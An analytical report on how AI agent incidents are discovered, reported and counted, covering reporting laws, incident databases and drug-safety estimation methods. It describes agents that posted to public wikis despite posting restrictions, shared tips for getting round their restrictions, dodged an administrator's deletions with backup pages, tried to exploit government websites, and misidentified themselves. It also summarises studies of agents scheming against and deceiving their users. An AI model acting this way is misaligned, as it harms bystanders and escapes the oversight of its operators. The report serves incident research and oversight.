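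Neither outlet mentions a minimum severity for the requirement. The White House described Anthropic's cases as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", which suggests that even an unprocessed web form can qualify. If so, the requirement would cover all the American acts in this section once the developer had found them. It is less clear whether it would oblige OpenAI to notify a foreign government, as in the Medicare case.

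California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect on January 1, 2026, sets a far higher threshold. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which may exclude a small model such as Haiku 4.5. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four situations:

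- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which the law defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

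None of the acts in this section comes close to qualifying. The law also gives members of the public a way to report such incidents, but the Philadelphia police could not have reported a tip they didn't know about. Reports go to the state and are exempt from its public records law, so the victim and the press might not learn about even a case that qualified.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The false tip might have qualified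 if it had led police to arrest an innocent person, but none of the acts appears to meet the threshold. The Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems will have little effect until the rules for those systems apply, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 at the earliest.

All three duties depend on the developer knowing what its agent did. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine days after finding the tip, which would have met even a 15-day deadline. A duty to report immediately could have removed at most those nine days from the total of 81. Such duties make a company more likely to report an act it has discovered, but they don't directly make discovery more likely. They could even discourage a company from searching, because it would have to disclose whatever it found. To shorten the other 72 days, a government would have to require developers to review their logs promptly,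 including logs of tests that nobody considers dangerous.

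## Agent traces found on a German wiki and in web archives

The false tip to the Philadelphia police left no public trace, but other agents have left traces on public websites. After the Hugging Face intrusion became known, several groups of independent researchers searched for such traces and found agents on many sites whose owners are not known to have complained.

### A search of old wikis

Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues in the Nightingale Collective published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on September 4, 2026. It describes about 18,000 posts that agents wrote on public sites from May onwards. Most were on DSE wiki, a German-language site for programmers that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade.

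Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the researchers began with a language model rather than a complaint. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, what kinds of website software would let a visitor add text just by opening a web address. Its answer included early wikis, so they asked for well-known examples and checked them.

OpenAI had given the agents timed research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post on it. On some old wikis, opening a specially written URL saves an edit, so a block on ordinary posting did not stop the agents. They swapped answers and tips for getting around their restrictions. According to Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026), many agents had the same questions as earlier agents, which made the shared answers useful.

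Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the researchers found the posts in late August. The last known burst of edits was on July 1 and 2. The evidence survived those two months because DSE wiki keeps a copy of every edit longer than 64 characters, even if someone later deletes the page. The same search would have found little on a site that kept no history.

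The 18,000 posts do not give a base rate of misbehavior, because one agent could write many posts and outsiders don't know how many agents had the same restrictions and followed them. The researchers could read only what the agents wrote in public, while OpenAI holds the written reasoning that might explain those posts.

### What the wiki's administrator did

The wiki's administrator, a bystander, noticed the agents' new posts on June 2, almost three months before the researchers did, and cleaned them up. Activity surged on June 16, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. By June 19 they had detected that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ".

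Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that the pages looked like spam to the administrator, who deleted about 100 a day while the agents created about 400. The agents also replaced the wiki's front page with their own links, and the administrator restored it nine times. The activity collapsed on June 22, but repairs took about five more weeks.

No complaint from the administrator has become public. Reuters could not reach the administrator for Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, but spoke to Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts the wiki. Leitner said the administrator had spent hours cleaning up and OpenAI had not been in touch. He declined to say whether he had contacted the authorities, so someone may have made a private report.

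The administrator noticed the harm, but it is unclear whether they failed to recognise the agents or recognised them and told nobody. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. A person clearing spam from a nearly abandoned website also has little reason to investigate who sent it. A public complaint might not have reached many people, since few were interested in the site.

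Some later coverage left out the administrator's discovery. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* states that the hijacking went unnoticed for three months, although it also mentions the moderator's attempts to delete the posts. Anyone who copied that statement into a database would wrongly record that no bystander had detected the harm.

OpenAI probably knew about the wiki in June as well. According to Mynavi News, 13 network addresses linked to OpenAI visited it the day before the activity collapsed. The timing is strong circumstantial evidence that staff saw the posts and stopped the agents, though it does not show what senior managers knew. According to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters had reported it, and did not say when it had learned of the case. The European Commission said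 on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but did not say when.

The search therefore publicised a harm that the administrator, and probably some OpenAI staff, had already known about since June.

### Finding more of the same agents

The researchers published their data, and others used it to search further. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Others searched for identical strings of text or for activity aimed at the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa.

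By September 9, Von Arx's group had counted credible traces on 23 more sites. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California non-profit, had counted 18, and a volunteer group called Swarmchasers at least 14. These totals overlap, so adding them together would count some sites more than once. Most of the finds Axios describes consisted of a handful of posts, and much of the evidence had no independent confirmation.

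The sites included a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher in Massachusetts set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and a hobbyists' site about text-editing software. The agents made close to 30 edits to the chemistry wiki between May and July, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. None of the sites' owners responded to Reuters. These owners are very unlike Scott Shambaugh or Hugging Face, and complaints alone would probably never have brought their cases to light.

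The number of publicly known sites rose from a few to more than 20 in five days, although most of the known activity had ended by early July. A plot of incidents by report date would show a sharp rise in misbehaviour in September, even though only the amount of searching had increased.

### Records from a link scanner and a web archive

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, searched public records from free services that visit web pages for users and keep copies of what they find. One is urlquery.net, which security workers use to check suspicious links. It opens the link in its own browser and usually publishes the result. Agents with limited web access could use it to load pages they couldn't load themselves.

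Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published tens of thousands of these records on September 23 in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. The clear evidence runs from March 6 to September 16, 2026. It begins with an agent that was trying to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics and used increasingly elaborate methods as each one failed. The researchers also found weaker traces from November 2025, but they are less confident that the same agents left them.

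A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request. Together, the two reports describe attempts to exploit security flaws at five organisations. The table combines their findings with the counts for New Mexico and Data USA from Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.

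| Target | Dates in 2026 | What the agents wanted | Hostile requests | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | May 25–26 | A photograph | 7 | Not established |
| Data USA, a site for public statistics | May 28 | Education data | 12 | Direct link to the wiki agents |
| Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | Divorce records from 1905 to 1911 | 13 of 899 requests | Similar tactics, but no confident attribution |
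| US Department of Education | June 17 | School statistics | At least 1 of more than 200,000 requests | Over 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai" |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June 20–21 | Prescription statistics | A few | Direct link to the wiki agents |

As far as the records show, nobody had asked the agents in these cases to attack a site. The agents were looking up facts and tried to exploit the sites when ordinary requests failed. The Department of Education requests match a question about school counsellors and racial bullying in four states from DeepSearchQA, a public test of web research.

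All the hacking attempts in the records appear to have failed. At the Australian institute, a firewall blocked the agents, so they fetched the file, which was public, from a server the institute used for testing. Agents also used aggressive methods short of hacking on sites belonging to the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, two other federal agencies and five states. Transluce found no case in either set of records in which agents reached non-public information.

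That is good news about the recorded requests, but it is weaker evidence about the agents' activity as a whole. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) notes that on June 14, agents used a disposable email address to try to register an account with urlquery.net, where account holders can keep their scans private. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours on the same kinds of public record and concluded that they could not rule out access to sensitive data because records had been erased or were inaccessible. According to Mint, the agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal on June 18 reached non-public files, and that portal is not among the five sites in the table.

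### Failed attempts and obscure victims

Transluce's searches can find the failed attacks that bystanders seldom report, because the archive kept the requests to the Department of Education whether or not they worked. The department might never have raised the matter itself. Transluce told it about the attempt on September 25, 100 days after the attempt, and a spokesperson said the department had observed no effect on its services, which leaves open whether anyone noticed the 200,000 requests at the time. The agents sent them through Arquivo.pt, so the department's logs presumably showed a Portuguese archive as the visitor, and the archive's public record was better evidence of what had happened than anything the department was likely to have.

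A deliberate search also depends less on the victim's fame, technical skill or willingness to complain. A chemistry teacher's wiki is as easy to search as a famous programmer's. But the searchers choose where to look, and they have reason to prefer places where agents are easy to recognise. Groups that find nothing also have less reason to publish, so the number of unsuccessful searches is unknown.

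The most important new bias is that these searches find only agents that passed through a service with public records. They are also more likely to find agents with restricted access. The wiki agents needed a public message board because OpenAI had not given them a way to communicate, and other agents used urlquery.net's browser because they had none of their own. An agent with a full browser could have gone straight to the target, leaving a trace only in that site's private logs. A developer that limits its agents' access may therefore produce more public evidence of misbehaviour than one that gives them free access.

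Nearly all of this activity also seems to come from training or testing, where many agents attempt the same hard questions. People using agents for their own work rarely create those conditions. Even a complete set of public traces would therefore be a poor basis for estimating how often customers' agents misbehave.

### Working out whose agents they were

Von Arx and colleagues had unusually good evidence for attribution. Besides the accounts' names, public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Many other companies use Azure too, so the visits from OpenAI's own addresses were stronger evidence. OpenAI's acknowledgement on September 5 confirmed the attribution.

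Cable and colleagues connected the Data USA and Australian attempts to the wiki agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched, and because the related urlquery.net traffic collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. They did not think the similarities were strong enough to attribute the Canadian requests to OpenAI with confidence.

An agent's own statement about its identity can be wrong. Between September 28 and October 8, agents on servers belonging to Tencent, a Chinese technology company, made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap, a map service owned by its rival Alibaba. They tried to find out, for example, which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. The Swarmchasers noticed that the agents seemed to be reading their report, so they added questions and a reply address to it in text that human readers couldn't see.

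Several agents, when asked, said they were Claude. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports that the Swarmchasers studied the agents' writing and thought this unlikely. A more plausible explanation was that Tencent had given other models instructions like those in Anthropic's coding software, which tell a model to call itself "Claude Code". Someone compiling an incident database who believed the replies would have attributed the case to Anthropic.

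Tencent later acknowledged that the agents were its own. TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* reports that the company said it had been evaluating third-party models, which it did not name, and not its own Hunyuan models. Because the models and their developers are unknown, the 2,600 attempts cannot count towards any model's base rate.

In both the German and the Chinese case, the company's admission made a probable attribution firm. If a company refuses to answer, its agents may stay listed as "unknown", and it would then look better in a comparison than a company that admits what happened.

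The Chinese case also shows that publishing the evidence can change what researchers find next. Agents that read a report about agents may pick up its vocabulary, as one did when it used the Swarmchasers' word "fleet". Pranksters could also copy the published usernames. Matching names and phrases are therefore stronger evidence for traces from before September 4 than for later ones.

### Whether OpenAI's agents are overrepresented

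Most of the traces that outsiders have linked to a developer came from OpenAI's agents. This could be because its agents misbehaved more, or because researchers had learned to recognize their traces. In a hypothetical example, two developers each have 200 agents that left public traces. Researchers know what pattern to look for in the first developer's traces, so they find 80 of its agents (40%) but only eight of the second's (4%). The first developer would then account for 91% of the record, even though both developers' agents behaved equally badly.

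An October 14 post by volunteers on Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page offers a limited check. It reports that MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5, which come from three other developers, tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency or get past checks designed to keep bots out. The models were taking public benchmark tests at the time, which is probably how the volunteers could name them. The volunteers did not establish that any model got past a check.

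Two other October posts describe agents searching historical newspapers and analysing a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. The model and operator are unknown in both. So when searchers looked beyond the pattern they already knew, they found other developers' agents and agents they couldn't attribute to anyone. The Amap case supports this, since those agents also used urlquery.net.

OpenAI's predominance is therefore at least partly a product of the search, but these few posts are not enough to tell how much. They don't include the number of runs for each model, and a handful of benchmark runs is hardly comparable with months of activity by OpenAI's agents. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* reports that the publicly known activity of OpenAI's agents still far exceeds that of other companies' agents. OpenAI may have trained more agents on tasks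 of this kind, it may have controlled them less well, or its agents may be more prone to misbehave. Public traces alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

That article describes another outside search, in which engineers at a startup called Parse found nearly a million shortened web links that OpenAI's agents had created during the attack on Hugging Face. The engineers started looking because they wrongly suspected that the agents had used Parse's service. OpenAI replied that it had not had a chance to review the report, but that the activity was consistent with what it was already investigating. It said it was prioritising the most serious incidents and expected the reviews and the notifications to affected organisations to take months.

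OpenAI has not published its list of cases, so nobody outside can check how many of these incidents were already on it. If most were, the outside searches have mainly made known incidents public sooner. Otherwise, OpenAI is missing incidents in its log review that strangers can find by searching public websites. In the meantime, the owner of a small wiki is more likely to hear about the agents from a volunteer or a reporter than from the company that ran them.

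## What lists of AI incidents include and leave out

Analysts usually start from a list that someone else has compiled, rather than from the blog posts, technical reports and server logs in which cases like these first appeared. They therefore see only the cases that met the compiler's entry rules. Compilers draw mainly on press reports, social media posts, or disclosures by developers and evaluators. Few entries in any of these lists describe an agent harming a bystander, though the reasons differ from list to list.

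### Press reports and public submissions

Anyone can propose an entry for the AI Incident Database through a web form, but someone must already have published an account of the event. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Its example of a near harm is self-driving cars running red lights, so an agent's failed attack could also qualify.

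The database held 962 incidents in March 2025. Its numbering reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 and has since passed 1670. Few recent entries concern agents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) puts only 11 of the 148 incidents added from May to July in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In at least five of those, people used AI for crime or manipulated it. One person sent a trading bot a Morse code message that got it to transfer $200,000 in tokens. The group also includes the deletion of Summer Yue's emails, which editors added at least nine weeks after it happened.

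At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo. The list has fewer incidents involving agents, even counting the whole world. Atherton, an editor of the database, had seen reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local coverage. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

The AI Incident Database has carried a similar warning since its early days. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the contents as "public incidents", meaning those that the popular or research press had covered. A research assistant found many of the first entries in the top three pages of Google results.

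*From Incidents to Insights* examined the 962 incidents and found that the reports were almost exclusively in English. Most submitters sent in one report, but a handful sent in hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors. Large technology companies had built or deployed the system in 35% of incidents. The study also found many cases about police technology, but suggests that this may be partly because a small team of editors submitted them. These figures don't measure how far the database departs from reality, because nobody has a complete count of AI harms to compare it with.

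Bystanders are fairly common in the database. Members of the public going about ordinary life were harmed in 39% of incidents and users in 35%, and some incidents harmed both. But many of these incidents involve cars, scams or deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio).

Companies seldom respond publicly. Editors had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents as responses, but *From Incidents to Insights* judged that 97% of them did not meet the database's definition, which requires an official public acknowledgement from a developer or deployer. Many recorded reactions from victims, lawmakers and others, or remarks journalists had obtained from a company. The study also found tentative evidence that organisations get better responses than individuals. After harming an organisation, Microsoft opened an investigation within a month, but it responded to racist posts by its chatbot Tay with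 a blog post. Details that only the company has, such as which model was running, are therefore likely to stay missing from a bystander's report.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the database's entries, so it has the same sampling bias. It classes about half of the incidents as intentional and only 2% as having occurred before deployment, though many of the serious agent cases of 2026 came from tests or training. Harm from testing rarely reaches the press unless the developer discloses it, which probably helps explain the 2% figure. The tracker's severity ratings are also uncertain. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated 10 incidents, and their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

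Lists also differ in what they count as one incident. OECD's monitor, which processes news articles automatically, lists about 18,900 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. But one of its entries, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers nearly 700 cases because they all came from one study. Paeth and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with systems that repeat the same failure. If an agent sends the same false claim to a hundred people, an editor could reasonably record one incident or a hundred.

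### Accounts posted on X

The study behind that single entry is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026). The researchers, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, wanted to find cases that the press would overlook. They searched X posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions.

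| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Collect posts with an AI term, a term for misbehaviour or alarm, and an image or shared chat link | 3,391,950 posts |
| A cheap language model removes clearly irrelevant posts | 183,420 posts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 scores the evidence from 0 to 9, and posts with at least 5 stay | 895 posts |
| Merge posts about the same event and remove experiments | 698 incidents |

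The total depends heavily on the scoring step. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a score that allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents.

The researchers checked the scoring model on 52 posts, where it agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers had agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but 52 posts are too few to reveal a rare error. If the model wrongly passed one in 400 of the irrelevant posts, about half of the 895 would be false alarms.

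Merging duplicates made a large difference for Yue's emails, which were the subject of 112 of the 895 posts. It worked less well for Replit, a coding service. The researchers counted five posts about Replit as five incidents, although their notes describe one as a later report of a database deletion already on the list and another as a follow-up on a deleted codebase.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not say how many of the people posting were bystanders, and the scoring model did not record who was harmed. Their examples suggest that bystanders were rare. Nearly all of the 26 incidents they use to illustrate particular behaviours involve an agent disobeying or deceiving its users. Only one, the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, clearly harmed an outsider. It was also the only incident in the study to score 8, and none scored 9.

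The entry rules largely explain this. The scoring model was instructed to give zero to any post without a transcript (a record of what the AI system wrote). Users can screenshot their own agent's output, but a bystander normally sees only the result, such as a missing booking. The search also required a term for AI, so it could not find posts by victims who had not connected the harm to an agent. The matplotlib case met the rules because the agent had argued in public.

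The list can still include harm to outsiders if an operator reports it. In one incident, Claude Code deleted a production system that held two and a half years of submissions from students, who were bystanders and had no transcript to post.

The researchers acknowledge that people can fake screenshots or mistake an ordinary error for scheming. They also note that X overrepresents technology workers and that confidentiality rules prevent many professionals from posting. They believe the true number of cases is almost certainly higher, but they cannot calculate a base rate because they have no count of the interactions in which nothing went wrong.

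### Cases from developers and evaluators

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. The June 2026 version has 44:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

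None came from a harmed outsider. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gives the total as 44, so the intrusion does not seem to have quickly led to new entries on the list.

METR's definition also excludes harm that an agent does to bystanders on its user's orders. An agent told to defame someone, for example, would not qualify, however much harm it did, because it has not acted against the user's intentions. In its own tests, METR had found more than 100 solutions in which a model cheated, and it included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. For the public cases, it had an AI agent search published documents and kept every incident described in enough detail.

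According to METR, none of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But an agent that had erased the evidence would have been unlikely to appear on the list. METR cautions that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

The AI Incident Database therefore has many cases of harm to bystanders but few involving agents, and the other two lists have the reverse. Combining all three would still leave out harms that no victim recognises and no developer finds. Enkrypt AI checks every record in its *Agent Incident Registry*, which covers only agents, against a published source and separates actual harm from researchers' demonstrations. These rules make the entries more reliable, but the registry still leaves out harms that nobody has written about.

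### Why openness can look like bad behaviour

Anthropic's system cards contributed seven times as many incidents to METR's list as OpenAI's blog post did. These counts depend on how many cases each company looked for, found and described in detail, so they do not show that Anthropic's models were seven times as likely to defy their users.

The same difficulty affects comparisons within one company. Of the 21 Anthropic cases, 13 involve Claude Mythos Preview, seven involve Opus 4.7 and one involves Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may have been the worst behaved of the three, or Anthropic may have tested it harder or written more about it. To find out, an evaluator would have to give all three models the same tasks and report every result, including runs where nothing went wrong.

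Legal risk can also discourage disclosure. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains why companies have not shared their incidents as he hoped when he founded the AI Incident Database. A written account of harm and its causes can become evidence in a lawsuit against the company, so the companies that understand a failure best have a strong reason not to write it down. He cites a March 2026 jury decision that held Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar cases pending.

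Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports McGregor's argument that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

McGregor would like companies to report failures without fear of punishment, as in aviation. For now, he advises them to collect incidents internally and have lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but outsiders would learn little about how often agents misbehave. He also advises governments to start with security incidents because they already have ways to collect them. This would suit a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but would probably leave out false endorsements and insulting blog posts.

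A company's openness should count in its favour when a regulator or customer judges how well it monitors its agents, but how its models behave is a separate question. The 21 Anthropic cases are still evidence that Anthropic's models can act against their users, but they do not show that other companies' models do so less often.

### What a rising count can mean

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. They acknowledge that changes in reporting, wider use or a greater propensity to scheme could explain the increase.

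The researchers tried to account for changes in attention. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter grew 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general grew 1.3-fold, so incidents grew faster than discussion. Dividing the 4.9-fold growth in incidents by 1.7 leaves growth of about 2.9-fold. If the use of agents also grew 2.9-fold, the base rate did not change. That much growth is plausible, since OpenClaw and several models designed for agents came out during the study.

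Discussion is also an imperfect measure of how willing people are to post evidence. The matplotlib attack and the deletion of Yue's emails both happened in the last month. After reading about them, a user whose agent had deleted a file might have been more likely to share a screenshot of an incident they would previously have ignored.

Later figures make it less clear that incidents are rising steadily. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, which grew out of the same project, counted over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure. If the observatory's method has not changed since the study, July was close to the level of February and March, and June was well below it. But the observatory may have changed its search or scoring, which would make the figures incomparable. The Hugging Face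 disclosures, also in July, drew attention to agents escaping control.

The AI Incident Database grew much more slowly. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) covers 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, and his next roundup (2026) adds 108 for November to January. The numbering implies another 109 for February to April, followed by the 148 for May to July. The database's quarterly additions barely rose in the quarter when the count from X was highest. This does not contradict the count from X, because most of the database's entries have nothing to do with agents and its growth depends on how much work the editors do. Neither series can be used to measure the trend in agent misbehaviour.

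Measuring incidents as a share of news coverage can also mislead. According to the OECD's monitor, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share could have fallen because AI has become safer, or because journalists are writing more about AI companies' profits and products.

Different data would test each explanation:

| Possible cause | Data that would test it |
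|---|---|
| More agent activity | Monthly counts of runs or tasks for each product, including how often agents contact outsiders |
| More attention | Regular surveys asking comparable groups of users and bystanders what they noticed and whether they reported it |
| More misbehaviour | Old and new models tested on the same tasks, and regular reviews of randomly chosen logs using the same method |

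Developers hold most of the activity data and logs, but outsiders could run the surveys, as well as the tests on any model that is still available. It would also help if the people who compile incident lists recorded both when an act happened and when somebody reported it.

A fixed set of tests would not show on its own whether the base rate has changed, because that rate also depends on what operators let their agents do. Random log reviews would detect a change where the logs cover the agents' actions. Activity counts would show whether a larger total came from more runs or a higher rate of harm per run.

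## Estimating unreported harm with methods from drug safety

People who compile incident lists cannot tell how much harm goes unreported. Drug regulators have the same problem, and medical researchers have measured it. Trials are too small and too short to reveal every side effect, so once a drug is on sale, regulators rely on doctors, and in many countries patients, to report suspected reactions. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) calls this voluntary reporting the cornerstone of effective drug monitoring. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a similar system for AI and uses the medical term "adverse event reporting".

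Doctors who don't report adverse drug reactions have some of the same reasons as bystanders who don't report agent misbehavior. According to Shalviri and colleagues, they may doubt that the drug caused the reaction, fear looking foolish, think one case adds nothing to medical knowledge, or lack the time. Some also fear blame or a lawsuit.

### How many side effects go unreported

The main review is still Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), which covers 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared the side effects that researchers found by searching intensively with those that had reached the official reporting system. Across the 43 estimates they yielded, the median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, with an interquartile range of 82% to 98%. At the median, there are about 17 times as many side effects as reports. The ratio is below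 6 at 82% and is 50 at 98%.

Doctors don't reliably report even serious drug reactions. Among studies that looked at serious reactions separately, the median share that went unreported was 95% in hospitals and 80% in general practice. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them.

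There seems to be no newer review of how many adverse drug reactions go unreported. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023) examines why they go unreported, and Shalviri and colleagues still cite Hazell and Shakir for the extent. Newer single studies also find underreporting. In *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions*, a Chinese study of cancer drugs, active monitoring found 160 reactions while voluntary reporting produced 50. The gap was widest for mild reactions (95 versus 15) and narrowest for severe ones (20 versus 15).

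Applying the 94% to AI agents would be a mistake, because the figure varies even between drugs. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) compared the number of reports with the number of reactions expected from each drug's use. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share of reactions reported ranged from roughly 0.01% to 44% depending on the reaction. The multiplier would therefore range from about 2 to about 10,000. For some other drugs the share exceeded 100%, presumably because the expected number was too low or some reports were mistaken.

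### Reports that follow publicity

In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients in New Zealand but kept the active one. Medsafe's *The Eltroxin formulation change* analyses the reports that the national monitoring centre received before and after newspapers and television covered patients' complaints in mid-June 2008. The weekly rates below are calculated from its totals.

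| Period | Reports | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 to September 2007 (any thyroxine product) | 14 | One every two to three years |
| October 2007 to mid-June 2008 | 41 | About 1 a week |
| Mid-June to August 31, 2008 | 622 | About 57 a week |

More patients were taking the new tablets because pharmacies were running out of the old ones over the same months, but that can hardly explain a fiftyfold rise. In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared the month before each of three television stories with the month after. The median number of reports per day rose from 0 to 13.5 after the first story and from 6 to 18.5 after the second. The rise after the third, from 12 to 15.5, could be chance. The increases were largest for symptoms the broadcasts had mentioned.

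Researchers disagree about what the extra reports meant. Faasse and colleagues treat the episode as a health scare. Dew, Gardner and colleagues argue in *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety* (2018) that publicity prompted people to report real reactions that usually go unreported. Medsafe's analysis offers some support for this, since 92 reports described improvement after the patient stopped taking the new tablets and 30 described symptoms that returned when the patient resumed them. But these patients knew which tablet they were taking, so their expectations could have influenced how they felt. Each explanation is probably right for some patients, but the number of reports can't show how many fit each one.

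Publicity about agents could likewise lead people to report real cases and to blame agents for things that humans did. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes a "spillover effect", in which attention to one drug increases reports about others of its type. A story about OpenClaw might similarly produce complaints about other coding agents.

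Reporting can also jump without news coverage. Shalviri and colleagues found that training sessions with reminder cards roughly tripled the number of reports from doctors, although the evidence was of low certainty and no study had counted false reports. A government campaign encouraging complaints about agents could have a similar effect.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Researchers can use a second list of cases to estimate how many the first one misses. The method is called capture–recapture because ecologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

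Suppose that N harmful acts took place. List A contains n₁ of them, list B contains n₂, and m acts appear on both. If the lists are independent, meaning that an act's presence on one does not change its chance of being on the other, then list A should contain about the same share of list B's acts as of all acts. That share is list A's detection probability, the number we need to turn reports into an estimate of acts:

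detection probability of list A ≈ m / n₂

N ≈ n₁ ÷ (m / n₂) = n₁n₂ / m

In an invented example, outsiders report 20 cases, a developer's log review finds 50, and 10 cases are on both lists. The outsiders reported 10 of the developer's 50 cases, so their detection probability is about 20%, and their 20 reports imply about 100 cases in total. The two lists together contain 60 different cases (20 + 50 − 10), which leaves about 40 that are on neither.

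Small lists make the estimate imprecise. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the formula that reduces the bias in small samples. With that version, the estimate for this example is 96 cases, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 63 to 130.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* (Rolland, Garnier and colleagues, 2021) applied the method at a French university hospital. Experts reviewed 3,641 hospital stays and found 460 cases of sudden kidney damage caused by drugs. Staff had reported 67 cases to the national drug-safety database, and 59 cases appeared in both sources. The estimated total was 521, so about 53 cases were in neither source. Staff had reported only 12.9% of the estimated total, although French law requires health professionals to report side effects, especially serious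 or unexpected ones.

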